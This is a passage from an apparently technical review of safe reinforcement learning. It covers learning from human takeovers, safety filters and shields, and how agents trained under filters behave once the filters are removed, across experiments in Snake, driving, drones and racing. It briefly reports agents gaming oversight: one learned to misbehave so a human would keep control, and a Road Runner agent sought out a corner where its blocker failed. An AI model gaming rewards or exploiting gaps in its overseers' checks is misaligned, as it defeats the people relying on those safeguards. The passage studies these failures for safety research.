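HG-DAgger, an early method, trains the learner to copy what the human did during each takeover and discards everything else. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues pointed out in *Learning from Interventions* (2020) that the timing of takeovers also contains information, and they extended the work in *Expert Intervention Learning* (2021). They proved that a learner can copy every recovery perfectly and still be arbitrarily bad at avoiding situations that require one, because nothing in its training data rewards avoiding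 them.

Their method sorts the steps of each drive into three groups. Steps that the human let pass count as good enough, the last 15 steps before a takeover count as bad, and the human's own steps are examples to copy. The learner fits a penalty for each action, which must be low for the good steps and high for the bad ones. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) later introduced a fuller model of when people intervene, which also learns from the moments when they don't.

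Spencer and colleagues tried their method on a one-tenth-scale car. The method needed 311 steps of human driving to learn a sharp right turn without collisions. HG-DAgger needed 223, but its finished policy weaved through the turn, with about 60% more jerky steering. The researchers tested the cars on the same turn they had trained them on, so the experiment did not test near transfer. The cost function was also a weighted sum of features the researchers had chosen, including the distance to the nearest obstacle, so the car did not have to discover that obstacles mattered, only how much.

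*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) used the timing of human takeovers as the only reward. The agent receives −1 for the step just before a takeover and 0 for every other step. With a discount γ of 0.99, an action ten steps earlier gets a value of about −0.90, so the agent also learns to avoid what leads up to a takeover. This helps when the human intervenes clumsily. If a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision, the car should learn to avoid getting into that position rather than copy the braking.

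In simulation, Luo and colleagues trained a two-legged walker with a poor expert that scored about 20 on a scale where a good policy scores 100. When the expert stepped in only when the walker's action was clearly worse than its own, the walker scored 103. When the expert stepped in at random, the walker scored 19, and HG-DAgger scored 12. Most of the useful information was therefore in the timing of the takeovers. After about 20 minutes of training, a real robot arm inserted a peg in 20 out of 20 trials, though Luo and colleagues don't state outright that the operator stayed out of those trials. But every takeover gives the same reward of −1, whether it prevented a scratch or a fatal crash, so the agent learns how soon a person is likely to step in but not what the person was preventing.

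In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) set action values directly. At each step where the human takes over, the human's action gets a value of +1 and the action the agent proposed gets −1. Ordinary value learning then spreads these values to other states. They could not use −1 as a normal reward, because the algorithm would need to know which state the agent's action led to, and that action never took effect. When they rewarded only the human's steps, the agent learned to misbehave so that the human would keep control.

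Peng and colleagues also found a partial remedy for forgetting. As an agent improves, human takeovers become rare and the training data fills with the agent's own uneventful driving, much as it filled with safe play in Pong. They therefore drew half of every training batch from the human takeovers. In one driving simulator, the trained agent completed 73% of its trips with this change and 33% without it.

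They tested their agents in a second simulator, with no human present, on routes not used in training. The agents reached their destination in 86% of episodes, after about 77 crashes in training. TD3, a standard reinforcement learning agent, had crashed about 1,740 times in training and reached its destination in only 70% of episodes, but it crashed about half as often in the test (0.47 times per episode against 0.90). TD3 also trained for 25 times as many steps and had access to the simulator's rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preventing harm rather than letting the agent experience it. The results do show that an agent can reach its destination in most episodes and still crash often when no human is there to take over.

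An agent that a person always rescues early gets little training in the most dangerous states. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) addressed this by predicting where the agent was heading. Their system shows the human the car's predicted path over the next second, and the human takes over if the path ends in a crash. The system then trains the agent to prefer the human's action in the current state and in the next four predicted states, which the car never reached. This assumes that the same correction would still be right a moment later, and performance fell when the researchers applied the correction much more than four steps ahead.

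After 10,000 training steps, these agents succeeded in 76% of episodes on new routes with no human present, compared with 46% for the method of Peng and colleagues and 1% for that of Spencer and colleagues. The agents generalised to new roads, a form of near transfer, but neither test included a kind of hazard that was absent from training.

### When people step in, and when they should

Many of these methods assume that a takeover follows a bad action. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with eight people who supervised simulated robot arms. Compared with the best available action, the robot's actions at takeover were hardly worse than its actions at other times. People usually took over after the robot had stopped making progress. A penalty on the last step before a takeover may therefore punish an action that had nothing wrong with it. The finding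 may not carry over to catastrophes, because a person watching a slow robot arm may behave differently from one who sees a crash coming.

The people's corrections were also often poor, and *ROVE* (2026) treats takeovers of humanoid robots as mixed in quality for a similar reason. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore gave the human's steps a bonus, to encourage the robot to try similar actions without having to copy them. They left the bonus out of the values of earlier states because it would have reinforced the actions that led to the takeover. Their robots had success rates 10–50% higher than competing methods.

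How early the human steps in also affects what the robot learns. In simulations by Spencer and colleagues, an overseer who intervened at the slightest fault kept the learner from reaching the varied states it needed to see, while one who rarely intervened taught it very little. In *TimelyDAgger* (2026), robots learned to open a drawer from expert data collected after the expert took over at one of six times, with the same amount of data for each. After training, the robots succeeded 42% of the time if the expert had taken over immediately and 78% if the expert had waited until step 80.

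For driving, *RoG-DAgger* (2026) simulates possible manoeuvres and delays the takeover until a crash is near but the car can still avoid it. Misjudging that point could cause a crash, whereas a similar error matters little when a robot is handling a drawer. An overseer who can't accept even one catastrophe has to step in early, so the learner sees less of the situations it would have to handle alone.

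## Experiments that remove the filter after training

The filter-off test is the most direct way to measure what an agent learned under its filter, because it measures the harm the agent causes, not the actions it proposes. The test needs a comparison, because even an agent that has learned from crashing will sometimes crash. The most informative studies therefore train some agents with the filter and others without it, then test both groups with the filter on and off. These studies use simulators, where crashes do no real damage.

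### Two snakes on one board

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) uses a two-player version of Snake. A snake wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first, or by making the other snake crash into it. At each crossing on the map, the snake chooses a direction. Before it arrives, the filter calculates how likely each direction is to end in a collision within a fixed number of steps, assuming the snake plays as safely as possible afterwards. The filter blocks every direction whose risk is above a threshold.

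The researchers trained four agents, each for 270,000 steps. One had no filter, and one had a strict filter that blocked any direction with a collision risk above 1%. A third had the strict filter and also received a penalty of 100 for every blocked direction, whether or not the agent tried it. The fourth received the same penalty but had a permissive filter that blocked only directions with a risk above 50%.

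Each finished policy then played 1,000 games without a filter and 1,000 with the strict filter. The policies were frozen, so the agents could not learn from these games.

| Training | Wins, filter off | Wins, filter on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 870 | 913 | 43 |
| Strict filter, no penalties | 698 | 906 | 208 |
| Strict filter, with penalties | 776 | 919 | 143 |
| Permissive filter, with penalties | 741 | 925 | 184 |

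The four agents did about equally well with the filter on, but when it was turned off, the agent that had trained without a filter won the most games by a wide margin. Penalties helped the other agents, but even with the strict filter they closed less than half of the gap.

Wins are only a rough guide to collisions, because a snake can also lose by eating too slowly. With the strict filter on, the agents never lost through a collision, so each agent's 75 to 94 losses were all games in which the other snake finished its apples first. The last column is a better estimate of how many games each agent lost by crashing once the filter was removed, but it is still imprecise because a filter that forces detours also changes which snake gets to the apples first. Könighofer and colleagues plotted collisions separately, using unfiltered games played at regular intervals during training, and the agent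 that trained without a filter again did best.

These agents earned a reward for winning by any means, which encouraged them to cut off the other snake at close range. The researchers also trained more cautious agents, which earned nothing for cutting off the other snake and kept away from it. The unfiltered agent again had the fewest collisions. Penalties from the strict filter clearly reduced collisions, but the agent with the permissive filter did no better than the agent with no penalties.

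### Did the penalties come too early?

Könighofer and colleagues suggest that penalties might not have helped more because the penalised action is further from the harm, which makes the danger harder to learn. The filter penalises a choice that could lead to a collision several steps later, while an unfiltered agent is punished for the collision itself. Their own results give some reason to doubt this explanation.

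The agent trained with the strict filter won more games than the agent trained with the permissive one, 776 against 741. That gap alone could be chance, at about 1.8 standard errors, but the cautious agents showed the same pattern more clearly. These results suggest that the distance between the penalty and the harm is not the main problem. If it were, the permissive filter should have taught the agent more, because it acts only when a collision is likely and so its penalties usually fall closer to the harm.

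An unfiltered snake also has to learn from a delayed penalty, because it is penalized when it crashes rather than at the crossing where it took the wrong turn. The filter penalizes the turn itself, which should make learning easier. The explanation could still hold for what the network sees. An imminent collision with a snake's body looks much the same every time, while turns with a 2% risk of a collision many steps later may have no obvious visual feature in common.

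A direct test would change only how far ahead the filter predicts. The Snake learning experiments varied only the threshold, but Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) compared filters that predicted different distances ahead in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*. They trained a simulated two-legged robot called a half-cheetah to run fast while keeping one part of its body within a range of heights. One filter predicted the height only after the next action, while others simulated several steps ahead.

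The agents trained with the one-step filter never broke the height limit in training, but they were consistently unsafe once the filter was removed. The agents trained with the look-ahead filters were consistently safe without them. The one-step filter had penalised actions immediately before the harm, where the penalty would fall under the distance explanation. The filters also differed in how they estimated risk, which may have affected the comparison, but the results are consistent with those from Snake.

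Wagener and colleagues suggest a different cause. Penalties can teach an agent to avoid blocked actions only if the filter leaves at least one permitted action in every state where it blocks something. A filter that looks one step ahead may intervene when the robot is already moving too fast for any action to keep it within the limit. The agent then receives the penalty whatever it does, and the reward it earned by running fast may still exceed that penalty. A filter that looks further ahead intervenes while the robot can still choose a safe action.

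### A penalty designed for running alone

Wagener and colleagues designed their penalty so that the finished policy could run without the filter. When the agent proposes an action that is too risky, a backup policy takes over and brings the robot to safety. The learning algorithm instead receives data in which the proposed action ends the episode with a reward of −1, so the agent also loses any later reward. Being blocked therefore counts as worse than entering an unsafe state, which ends the useful part of the episode with a reward of 0.

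The filter compares the proposed action with what the backup policy would do in the same state. It intervenes if the proposal raises the estimated risk by more than a set amount. If the risk estimates are accurate and that amount is zero, the following guarantee holds for the policy without its filter:

P(failure of the policy) ≤ P(failure of the backup) + ε

Both probabilities give less weight to failures that happen later. The number ε is the gap between the policy's return in the penalised training task and the best possible return. If the backup fails 1% of the time and ε is 0.02, the policy fails at most 3% of the time.

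However, an ε of 0.02 is hard to reach. The reward can be as high as 1 per step, so with a discount of 0.99 the return can approach 100. A policy within 1% of a return of 100 has an ε of 1, and the guarantee then doesn't rule out failure every time. A larger penalty helps, because the proof divides ε by the penalty. With a penalty of 100, an ε of 1 would add only one percentage point to the failure rate. But a larger penalty also weakens the guarantee about how much reward the policy earns.

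This result is consistent with the earlier argument that an agent cannot learn from blocked attempts whether an action is dangerous. The agent learns to stay where the filter would not intervene, and it is safe there because the filter's risk estimates are good. It does not need to learn what harm the blocked actions would have caused.

### Cars with their filters switched off

In *ShieldNN*, Ferlez, Elnaggar and colleagues (2020) trained three agents to drive along a curved road in a simulator. The first practised on an empty road, which made it a useful extra comparison because it had never encountered the hazard. The other two practised with stationary pedestrians placed at random, one with a filter and one without. The filter corrected the steering whenever the car was about to come too close to a pedestrian.

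After 6,000 training episodes, the researchers tested each agent in 200 episodes with the filter off and 200 with it on. They then repeated the tests with the pedestrians moved at random, typically by a metre or two.

| Training | Episodes with a collision, filter off | Filter off, pedestrians moved | Filter on, either test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 99.5% | 79.5% | 0.5% |
| Pedestrians, no filter | 8.5% | 34% | 0% |
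| Pedestrians, with filter | 44% | 60% | 0% |

The agent trained with the filter hit pedestrians about five times as often as the one trained without it. But it did much better than the agent trained on the empty road, so it had learned something about avoiding people. It may have learned this from the reward instead of the filter, because the reward included a term for keeping away from obstacles, which an agent can learn from without crashing or being corrected.

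Moving the pedestrians was a mild test of near transfer, and neither agent did well. The collision rate of the agent without a filter rose fourfold, so even after thousands of real collisions, it had partly learned where pedestrians tended to stand. The agent trained on the empty road improved, presumably because some pedestrians were no longer in its usual path.

The filter also made the car hit the kerb more often. By the end of training, the agent with the filter was hitting it in 30% of episodes, compared with 8% for the agent without one. The filter didn't protect against hitting the kerb, and it sometimes steered the car towards the edge of the road to avoid pedestrians.

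More recent work on racing shows that even perfect examples of safe behaviour may not produce a safe policy. Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, note that a filter's guarantee covers the filter's output, so it doesn't apply to a policy running without the filter. They trained a simulated racing car to copy an expert program. The expert drove fast but broke the track limits in 31 of 120 test episodes without a filter and in none with one.

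A network that copied the unfiltered expert broke the limits in 55 of 360 episodes, or 15%. A network that copied the filtered expert still broke them in 24 of 360, or 7%, and it drove more slowly. Every action it had copied was safe, but it reproduced them with small errors. Ordinary imitation training gives a small steering error towards the edge of the track the same penalty as an equal error towards the middle.

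Cao and Borrelli reduced the rate to 7 in 720 episodes, or about 1%, without slowing the car down. After each step of training the network to copy the expert, their method uses the filter to find the safe action closest to the network's own and adjusts the network towards it. It repeats this correction up to eight times before the next copying step.

The method also changed which situations the car met in training. The car drove itself for much of the training, and the expert provided the right action for each state it reached. Cao and Borrelli trained new networks on the data from one version of their method, using plain copying with no corrections. These networks broke the limits in 13 of 360 episodes, compared with 110 of 360 for new networks trained the same way on data from ordinary copying. Most of the benefit therefore came from the data the safer car had collected, because the expert's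 advice was safer in the states that car had visited.

### Taking away a mask

Huang and Ontañón tested whether an agent trained under masking learns which actions to avoid. They used a simple strategy game in which the agent sends a worker to gather resources. On each turn, the agent first picks a square on the map, and the unit on that square carries out its order. Usually only two squares hold a unit the agent can use, so a random pick on the largest map, which has 576 squares, would be wrong 99.7% of the time. The researchers trained agents with a mask that allowed only squares with usable units, then removed the mask.

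With the mask, the agents earned the full 40 points on every map. Without it, they averaged 33.5 points on the smallest map, 25.9 on the next, and about 17 on the two largest. On the largest map, they picked a square with no unit about 150 times in a game of at most 200 turns. This was still better than guessing, so training had made them more likely to pick the right squares even though the mask had blocked every wrong choice during training.

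The agent loses only a turn when it makes an invalid choice in this game, so it could make 150 such mistakes and still collect points. If those mistakes had been fatal, the first would have ended the game.

Other agents trained without a mask and were penalised for each invalid choice, though the game ignored the choice itself. On the smallest map, agents trained with a penalty of 0.01 earned all 40 points and made almost no invalid choices. A penalty of 1 also eliminated invalid choices, but these agents collected nothing. On the larger maps, agents averaged at most 1 point at every penalty size tested. Most of the penalised agents had learned to avoid invalid choices but not to earn points.

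*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann et al., 2026) describes how an agent can learn to avoid an action too broadly. Suppose an agent has to walk down a corridor to a staircase and then choose "descend". That action is useless in the corridor, so each update there makes the agent less likely to choose it. The same network weights determine what the agent does at the staircase, so it becomes less likely to descend there too, before it has ever reached the staircase.

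For a simplified type of network, they proved that the probability of choosing the action on first reaching the staircase is at most

e^(−K) / n

Here n is the number of actions, and K measures how much the updates in the corridor have carried over to the staircase. With 20 actions, an untrained agent would choose "descend" 5% of the time. Once K reaches 3, the trained agent chooses it at most 0.25% of the time. The agent has learned to avoid descending in general, rather than only where there are no stairs.

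A mask prevents this, but nothing in training then teaches the network to tell a staircase from a corridor, so the policy fails when the mask is removed. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore trained the network to predict which actions were valid while the true mask was still on. Afterwards, the agent used its own predictions as a mask and scored 43.2, compared with 43.9 with the true mask.

Their definition of an invalid action includes unsafe ones such as walking into lava, so the method could apply to catastrophes as well. But an agent that uses it still has a filter, now a learned imitation of the original, much like a Blocker. The network also learned from a correct label for every action in each state it visited, which is far more information than an agent gets from occasional vetoes. It may still misjudge rare actions, and in a safety application those errors could matter most.

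### Removing the filter gradually

Once their filter was removed, the agents in Snake did worse than an agent that had never had one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022), a study from the same year, found that agents that had started with a filter did better than those that had not. It used six small grid worlds in which the agent can't see everything it needs to know. In one, the agent crosses a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it is. In another, it has to reach a door before a faster robot catches it.

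The filter masked forbidden actions and added no penalties. Some agents never had it and some kept it throughout. For others, the researchers removed it after 1,000 episodes, either all at once or by gradually lowering the probability of applying it from 1 to 0. These agents kept learning during and after the removal.

| Filter | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
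| Never on | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

The paper's table labels these numbers as violations per episode, but an agent can have at most one violation in an episode, so they must be totals over 5,000 episodes, averaged across the six worlds. On that reading, agents that never had a filter broke the safety rule in 63% of their training episodes. If the totals after learning also cover 5,000 episodes, as the caption suggests, the final rates were 20% with no filter, 10% after sudden removal and 0.1% after gradual removal.

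The results differ from those in Snake mainly because Carr and colleagues let their agents keep learning after the filter was removed. An agent that fell into a trap in the maze received a reward of −1,000 and could change its policy. The snakes' policies were frozen in the final test, so they repeated their mistakes. The Snake experiment therefore measured only what agents had learned under the filter, while the grid-world experiment also measured what they learned afterwards.

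The results just after removal are closer to those from Snake. After suddenly losing the filter, agents broke the rule in nearly half of their roughly 4,000 remaining training episodes. Carr and colleagues describe such agents as too reliant on the filter.

The two studies also had different comparison groups. The snake that trained without a filter learned the game well, but many unfiltered agents in the grid worlds hardly learned their tasks, because they seldom reached the goal and so seldom received a reward. In one world, they settled in a corner out of reach of the patrolling robots and never went for the goal. A filter kept agents alive long enough to find the goal and learn a route to it. This gave them an advantage that had little to do with understanding the danger.

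It is harder to explain why gradual removal worked so much better than sudden removal. Agents that lost the filter suddenly made about 70 times as many mistakes, so having too few to learn from can't explain their worse results. The reason may be that the learning algorithm scores actions by the return of the whole episode. When the filter fades slowly, most episodes still end well, so the occasional failure stands out. When it disappears at once, an agent may fail so often that it has few successes to learn from. The averages may also hide large differences between worlds. If agents failed in almost every remaining episode in three worlds and in none of the others, the average would be near 2,000, close to the 1,867 that the researchers observed.

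Gradually removing the filter teaches the agent by allowing some of the harm to happen. Carr and colleagues suggest removing a filter when it is too cautious or when a violation would be unfortunate but not critical to safety. If a violation would be catastrophic, even one during training is too many, and the average was 27. The method could still be useful in a simulator, before the agent is released without a filter.

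### What a passing policy may have learned

Only a very long filter-off test can establish that a policy is safe enough to prevent a rare catastrophe. If a policy has no collisions in 200 test episodes, its true collision rate could still be as high as 1.5% at 95% confidence, which for a car would mean an average of one collision every 67 trips.

Even a very long test can't show why a policy avoids the harm. The filter in the driving study kept the centres of the car and a pedestrian at least 4 metres apart, although a collision was possible only within 2.3 metres. If an agent trained with that filter had passed the test perfectly, it might have learned that hitting people is bad and how much room it needs to avoid them, or it might have learned to keep 4 metres away from the centre of any obstacle.

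Both policies would pass every test with pedestrians, including one that moved them to new places. They would behave differently if the obstacle were a 12-metre lorry parked across the road. Its front and back are 6 metres from its centre, so a car that kept only 4 metres from the centre could drive into it. The agents that Ferlez and colleagues trained received only the distance and angle to an obstacle, so they had no way to learn that its size mattered. To find out whether an agent has learned more than the filter's old boundary, a tester has to change the hazard so that the boundary is in the wrong place.

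## The case for keeping the filter on permanently

An engineer can avoid most of the failures in the previous section by never removing the filter. Lifts have a similar safeguard, an interlock that cuts power to the motor while the doors are open. Inspectors test the lift and the interlock together, and passengers never ride without the interlock. On this view, a robot and its filter are also a single machine, so it doesn't matter whether the agent understands why an action is bad or what it would do without the filter.

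A permanent filter also saves work, because engineers can build and check it once and then use it with many agents, as long as the robot's dynamics and the list of unacceptable outcomes stay the same. The usual objection is that a filter prevents an agent from becoming as good at its task as it could have been.

### What the theorem proves

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* answers this objection with the theorem mentioned earlier. The theorem starts from the safe set, which contains every state from which some policy could avoid failure forever. A car that is moving too fast to stop before a wall hasn't crashed yet, but it has left the safe set. A safe action is one that keeps the system in the safe set however chance events turn out.

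A perfect filter always outputs a safe action and never changes an action that was already safe. The theorem assumes that such a filter exists, that training always starts in the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the filter nor the world changes over time. Under these assumptions, the system never leaves the safe set during training, whichever learning algorithm the engineer uses. The theorem also guarantees that any algorithm that converges on ordinary problems converges with the filter on. Finally, a policy that is optimal with the filter earns as much as the best policy that never fails, provided it is run through the same filter.

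The last part follows from an equation:

max over all a of [r(s, φ(s, a)) + γV(s′)] = max over safe b of [r(s, b) + γV(s′)]

Here φ(s, a) is the action that takes effect when the agent proposes a in state s, and V(s′) is the average value of the next state. The left side is the best an agent can do with the filter, and the right side is the best any safe agent can do. The two are equal because only safe actions get through the filter, and the agent can carry out any safe action by proposing it.

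In the earlier ledge example, a robot that always proposes "cut" is optimal in this sense, because the filter changes each proposal to "go round", the robot earns +5, and no safe policy earns more. The guarantee holds whether or not the robot has learned anything about the drop. It doesn't cover an overcautious filter, such as one that blocks a safe shortcut.

The experiments used a simulated car with two tasks, driving to a goal among pillars and circling quickly inside a square wall. A look-ahead filter simulated each proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a backup policy, and allowed the action only if the car could come to a stop. It prevented every violation in five training runs on each task. A second filter, which used a neural network's estimate of safety, allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred without a filter. The filtered agents scored at least as well as two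 kinds of unfiltered agent, and in the circling task the agent with the look-ahead filter also learned faster.

### Learning to cooperate with the filter

An agent can perform well with a filter only if it has learned to act with that filter on. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained four-legged robots to play a game in which each tries to reach the opponent's end of a small field. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers first trained a filter against a simulated opponent that tried to make the robot fail. They then trained the playing policy with the filter on, but gave it no information about the filter and no penalty when the filter overrode it.

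They describe the policy as learning to "cooperate with the filter". The ledge example shows how this can happen without a penalty. If an override wasted so much time that the robot lost 2 points, proposing "cut" would earn 3 and proposing "go round" would earn 5. The robot would learn to propose "go round", but only because overrides are slow.

In simulation, robots trained with the filter won 76.5% of their games, compared with 56.0% for the best of eight alternatives. Four of the alternatives were policies trained without a filter, and the other four were the same policies with the filter added afterwards. Adding the filter made all four policies safer but changed their win rates by at most 7.4 percentage points. In a version of the game with an attacker and a defender, adding the filter cut the best unfiltered policy's win rate from 68% to 46% and made the policy no safer. Wu and colleagues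 explain that policies trained without the filter kept proposing unsafe moves, so the filter interrupted them too often for them to play well.

When the robots played a human, the policy trained with the filter succeeded in seven of ten attacks and seven of ten defences, compared with five and six for the best alternative. But the filter was a learned approximation of a perfect one, and even with it on, the robots broke a safety rule in 10% of the simulated games between equal players. That rate may be acceptable in a game, but it would not be if each violation were a catastrophe.

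Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, compared three ways of using a filter in training: filtering the agent's actions, penalising the agent in proportion to the size of each correction, and starting episodes only in states from which the filter could find a safe path. They tried every combination on a simulated drone flying a figure of eight, and evaluated each agent together with its filter.

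Combining all three worked best. With the filter on in the final test, the drone scored 214 out of 250, compared with 200 for an agent trained without the filter or any penalty. It also flew more smoothly. Agents trained without a filter often "chatter" when one is added, repeatedly pushing against a limit and getting pushed back. During training, the share of steps that broke a limit fell from 83% to 0.2%. The remaining violations occurred because the researchers had softened the limits to make training easier.

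An ordinary penalty for breaking the limits produced much of the same improvement in the final score. In simulation, an agent trained with this penalty and no filter scored 210. On a real drone, the best filtered training scored 316 out of a maximum of 375, the ordinary penalty scored 312, and training with neither scored 264. The filter's larger advantage was preventing violations during training.

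Penalising the size of the correction also solves what Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call "action aliasing" in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. Suppose a filter limits a car's steering to 10 degrees. Proposals of 15 and 40 degrees both become 10 and earn the same reward, so the agent can't tell which was closer to being safe. If the penalty is the square of the correction, the penalties are 25 and 900, and the agent learns to steer less sharply. The agent can learn from the penalty how far its proposal was from the limit, but not why the limit is there.

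### Fewer interventions

A filter often has less to correct as training goes on, but concluding that the agent has learned what the filter protects against requires separate evidence.

Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, trained a simulated car to drift along a curved path. The filter made large changes to the agent's planned curves early in training and very small ones by the end. Zhou and colleagues took this as evidence that the agent could now produce safe actions by itself. They suggested that engineers could omit the filter after enough training when computing time is short, but they didn't test the trained agent without it. The reward also penalised the car for straying from the path, so the agent could have learned to stay on it without learning anything from the filter.

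Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues ran a test with the filter off, and it shows why a good score with the filter on is not enough. The weight in the table multiplies the penalty for corrections.

| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 per violation | 210 | 222 |
| Filter, correction weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
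| Filter, correction weight 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, correction weight 100 | 202 | 202 |

The agent trained with a weight of 1 scored highest with its filter on but could barely fly the course without it. An agent trained with a weight of 10 scored only three points lower with the filter on and could fly the course without it. Every agent broke the safety limits once the filter was off. An engineer who tests only the agent and filter together would choose the weight of 1, which is the right choice only if the filter never comes off or fails.

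Some designs don't try to teach the agent about danger. *FAITH* keeps every safety term out of the agent's reward, so the agent adapts to interventions only because they affect how well it does the task. This avoids trading safety against performance within one policy, but it leaves the filter responsible for all safety.

### When the filter's model is wrong

A filter's guarantee depends on assumptions about the world, such as how well tyres grip the road. Engineers use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which these assumptions hold. In *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, Borquez and Fisac (2026) tested filters outside this domain. They built filters for a simulated racing car using the correct friction, then lowered the friction by about 40% without updating the filters.

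At the original friction, the car crashed in 45 of 60 laps without a filter and in none with one. At the lower friction, it crashed in every lap without a filter. A permissive filter, which let the car use up its clearance quickly, allowed ten crashes, while a cautious one still prevented them all. This is a problem for the theorem's practical advice to use the most permissive filter available. Such a filter reduces performance the least when its model is right, but it leaves the smallest margin for error when the model is wrong.

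Borquez and Fisac made the filter more cautious whenever the agent's observations looked unfamiliar. The car then completed all 60 laps at the lower friction, half a second faster on average than with the cautious filter. But their measure of familiarity couldn't detect friction. Familiarity fell at sharp corners because the agent had trained on gentle ones, and sharp corners happened to be where low friction was most dangerous. The filter would presumably have stayed permissive on an icy corner that looked familiar.

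Other filters try to measure how uncertain their own models are. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) describes filters that keep the agent out of regions where the model is uncertain and let it go further as more data comes in. This works only if the model is uncertain where it is wrong. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on a simulated car, then added a slippery region where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. One existing filter measured uncertainty by comparing the predictions of several networks. The networks agreed but were all wrong, so the filter didn't intervene in time and the car crashed.

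Cao and Bansal instead compared each prediction with what happened next. When the errors grew, their filter considered a wider range of possible states and acted on the worst of them. It steered the car away from the obstacle in the same test, and when a real robot arm threw a tomato into a bin using out-of-date camera images, it prevented more failures than existing filters. The filter has no formal safety guarantee, however, and it can react to a wrong model only after the model has made observable errors, which may be too late if the first error is fatal.

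Even small errors in a filter's model can make it less effective. Bolla (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, tested a filter on simulated robot arms. The filter simulates the arm's next movement and looks for a safer one if that movement would cause harm, such as by knocking something over. With an exact copy of the simulator, the filter raised the share of safe episodes by 11.5 percentage points on one set of tasks. Typical errors of about 3 mm in object positions removed 70% of that gain, but only 34% of the gain on another set. Bolla also trained networks to do the filter's job. They were good at recognising dangerous situations but little better than chance at choosing the safest action within one.

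### Hazards nobody specified

A filter with a perfect model can still allow a harm missing from its list. In *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) describe a robot asked to move a desk lamp whose cord is caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. A filter that only keeps the robot's arm from hitting the pitcher would let the robot pull the pitcher off the table by the cord. They also point to trials of a walking robot whose filter derived its own rules from camera images. The remaining failures in those trials came from misreading the situation or drawing a boundary in the wrong place, not from failing to enforce the boundary.

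A filter's good average can hide a gap in what it detects. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026), a filter that couldn't detect a block in the scene still met its overall limit on accepted hazards, but it let through a much larger share of the hazards that the block caused.

Engineers can make a filter easier to update. *AnySafe* (2025) compares three fixed filters, each built for a different unsafe region, with an adjustable filter that takes an image of the situation to avoid. When the researchers chose a new unsafe region between two of the old ones, the adjustable filter recognised it and the fixed filters did not. Someone still had to know about the hazard to supply the image.

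A filter also needs a safe action to replace the one it blocks. At the ledge, the robot could always go round. But a household robot that stops halfway through a task may be holding a full container, and Tsai and colleagues note that it must still put the load down safely. Whether a fallback is safe can also depend on the room the robot is in.

### Would an agent that understood do better?

These limits don't show that engineers should rely on the agent's understanding instead. What an agent learns also depends on its training and isn't guaranteed to hold in other conditions. The racing agent that crashed in 45 of 60 laps had trained on easier tracks, and its filter kept it safe on the harder ones. In the robot game, the policies trained without a filter had experienced thousands of simulated failures, but even the safest broke a rule in about 16% of games between equal players.

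Those agents may not have understood the danger well enough, but an engineer would have had trouble finding that out in advance. When a filter is based on a written model, an engineer can prove what follows if the model is right, but can usually only test a neural network on a sample of situations. The difference is smaller when the filter is also a neural network, as it was in the robot game.

Engineers can keep the filter on permanently and also train the agent to propose fewer dangerous actions. Suppose the filter misses one dangerous proposal in 1,000. An agent that relies on the filter and proposes something dangerous on 10% of trips will cause harm about once in 10,000 trips. An agent that proposes something dangerous on only 0.1% of trips will cause harm about once in a million, which makes the combined system a hundred times safer even with the filter still on.

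This calculation assumes that the filter is equally likely to miss either agent's dangerous proposals. An agent that learns about danger only from the filter's interventions learns nothing about the hazards the filter always misses. It may even learn to seek them out, as the Road Runner agent did when it found a corner where the Blocker failed to stop it from dying. The agent can add protection against those hazards only if it learns about them from another source.

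## Learning from harm that happens, and how far it carries to new situations

Agents learn most directly that an action is bad by suffering the harm it causes. Researchers usually judge blocked agents against agents that learned this way, and in Snake the unfiltered agent won the most games. But an agent can forget a harm it has suffered, or learn that the risk is worth taking, and it may not recognise the same danger in a new place.

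### A separate memory for danger

The blocked agent in Pong kept forgetting that the forbidden zone was bad, and agents that learn from real harm have the same problem. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) built a small game called Adventure Seeker to show this in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*. A player stands on a hill that rises to the right. The player's position is a number between 0 and 1, each move changes it by about 0.01, and the reward on each turn equals the position. If the player goes past either end, they fall off and the episode ends. The best policy is to stay high on the hill and step back whenever the edge is too close.

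A deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network in place of a table of values, soon learned to play well. With more training, it began always moving right, and it kept falling for as long as it kept learning. A DQN learns from a replay buffer, a store of recent steps in which new ones replace the oldest. Once a careful agent's falls have left the buffer, the agent can learn from the remaining steps only that higher is better. A larger penalty doesn't help, because it leaves the buffer along with the falls. Keeping every step would only delay the problem, since falls would make up a smaller and smaller share of the data. Lipton and colleagues describe a similar danger for a robot barber rewarded for a close shave, because the reward keeps rising until the razor cuts the customer.

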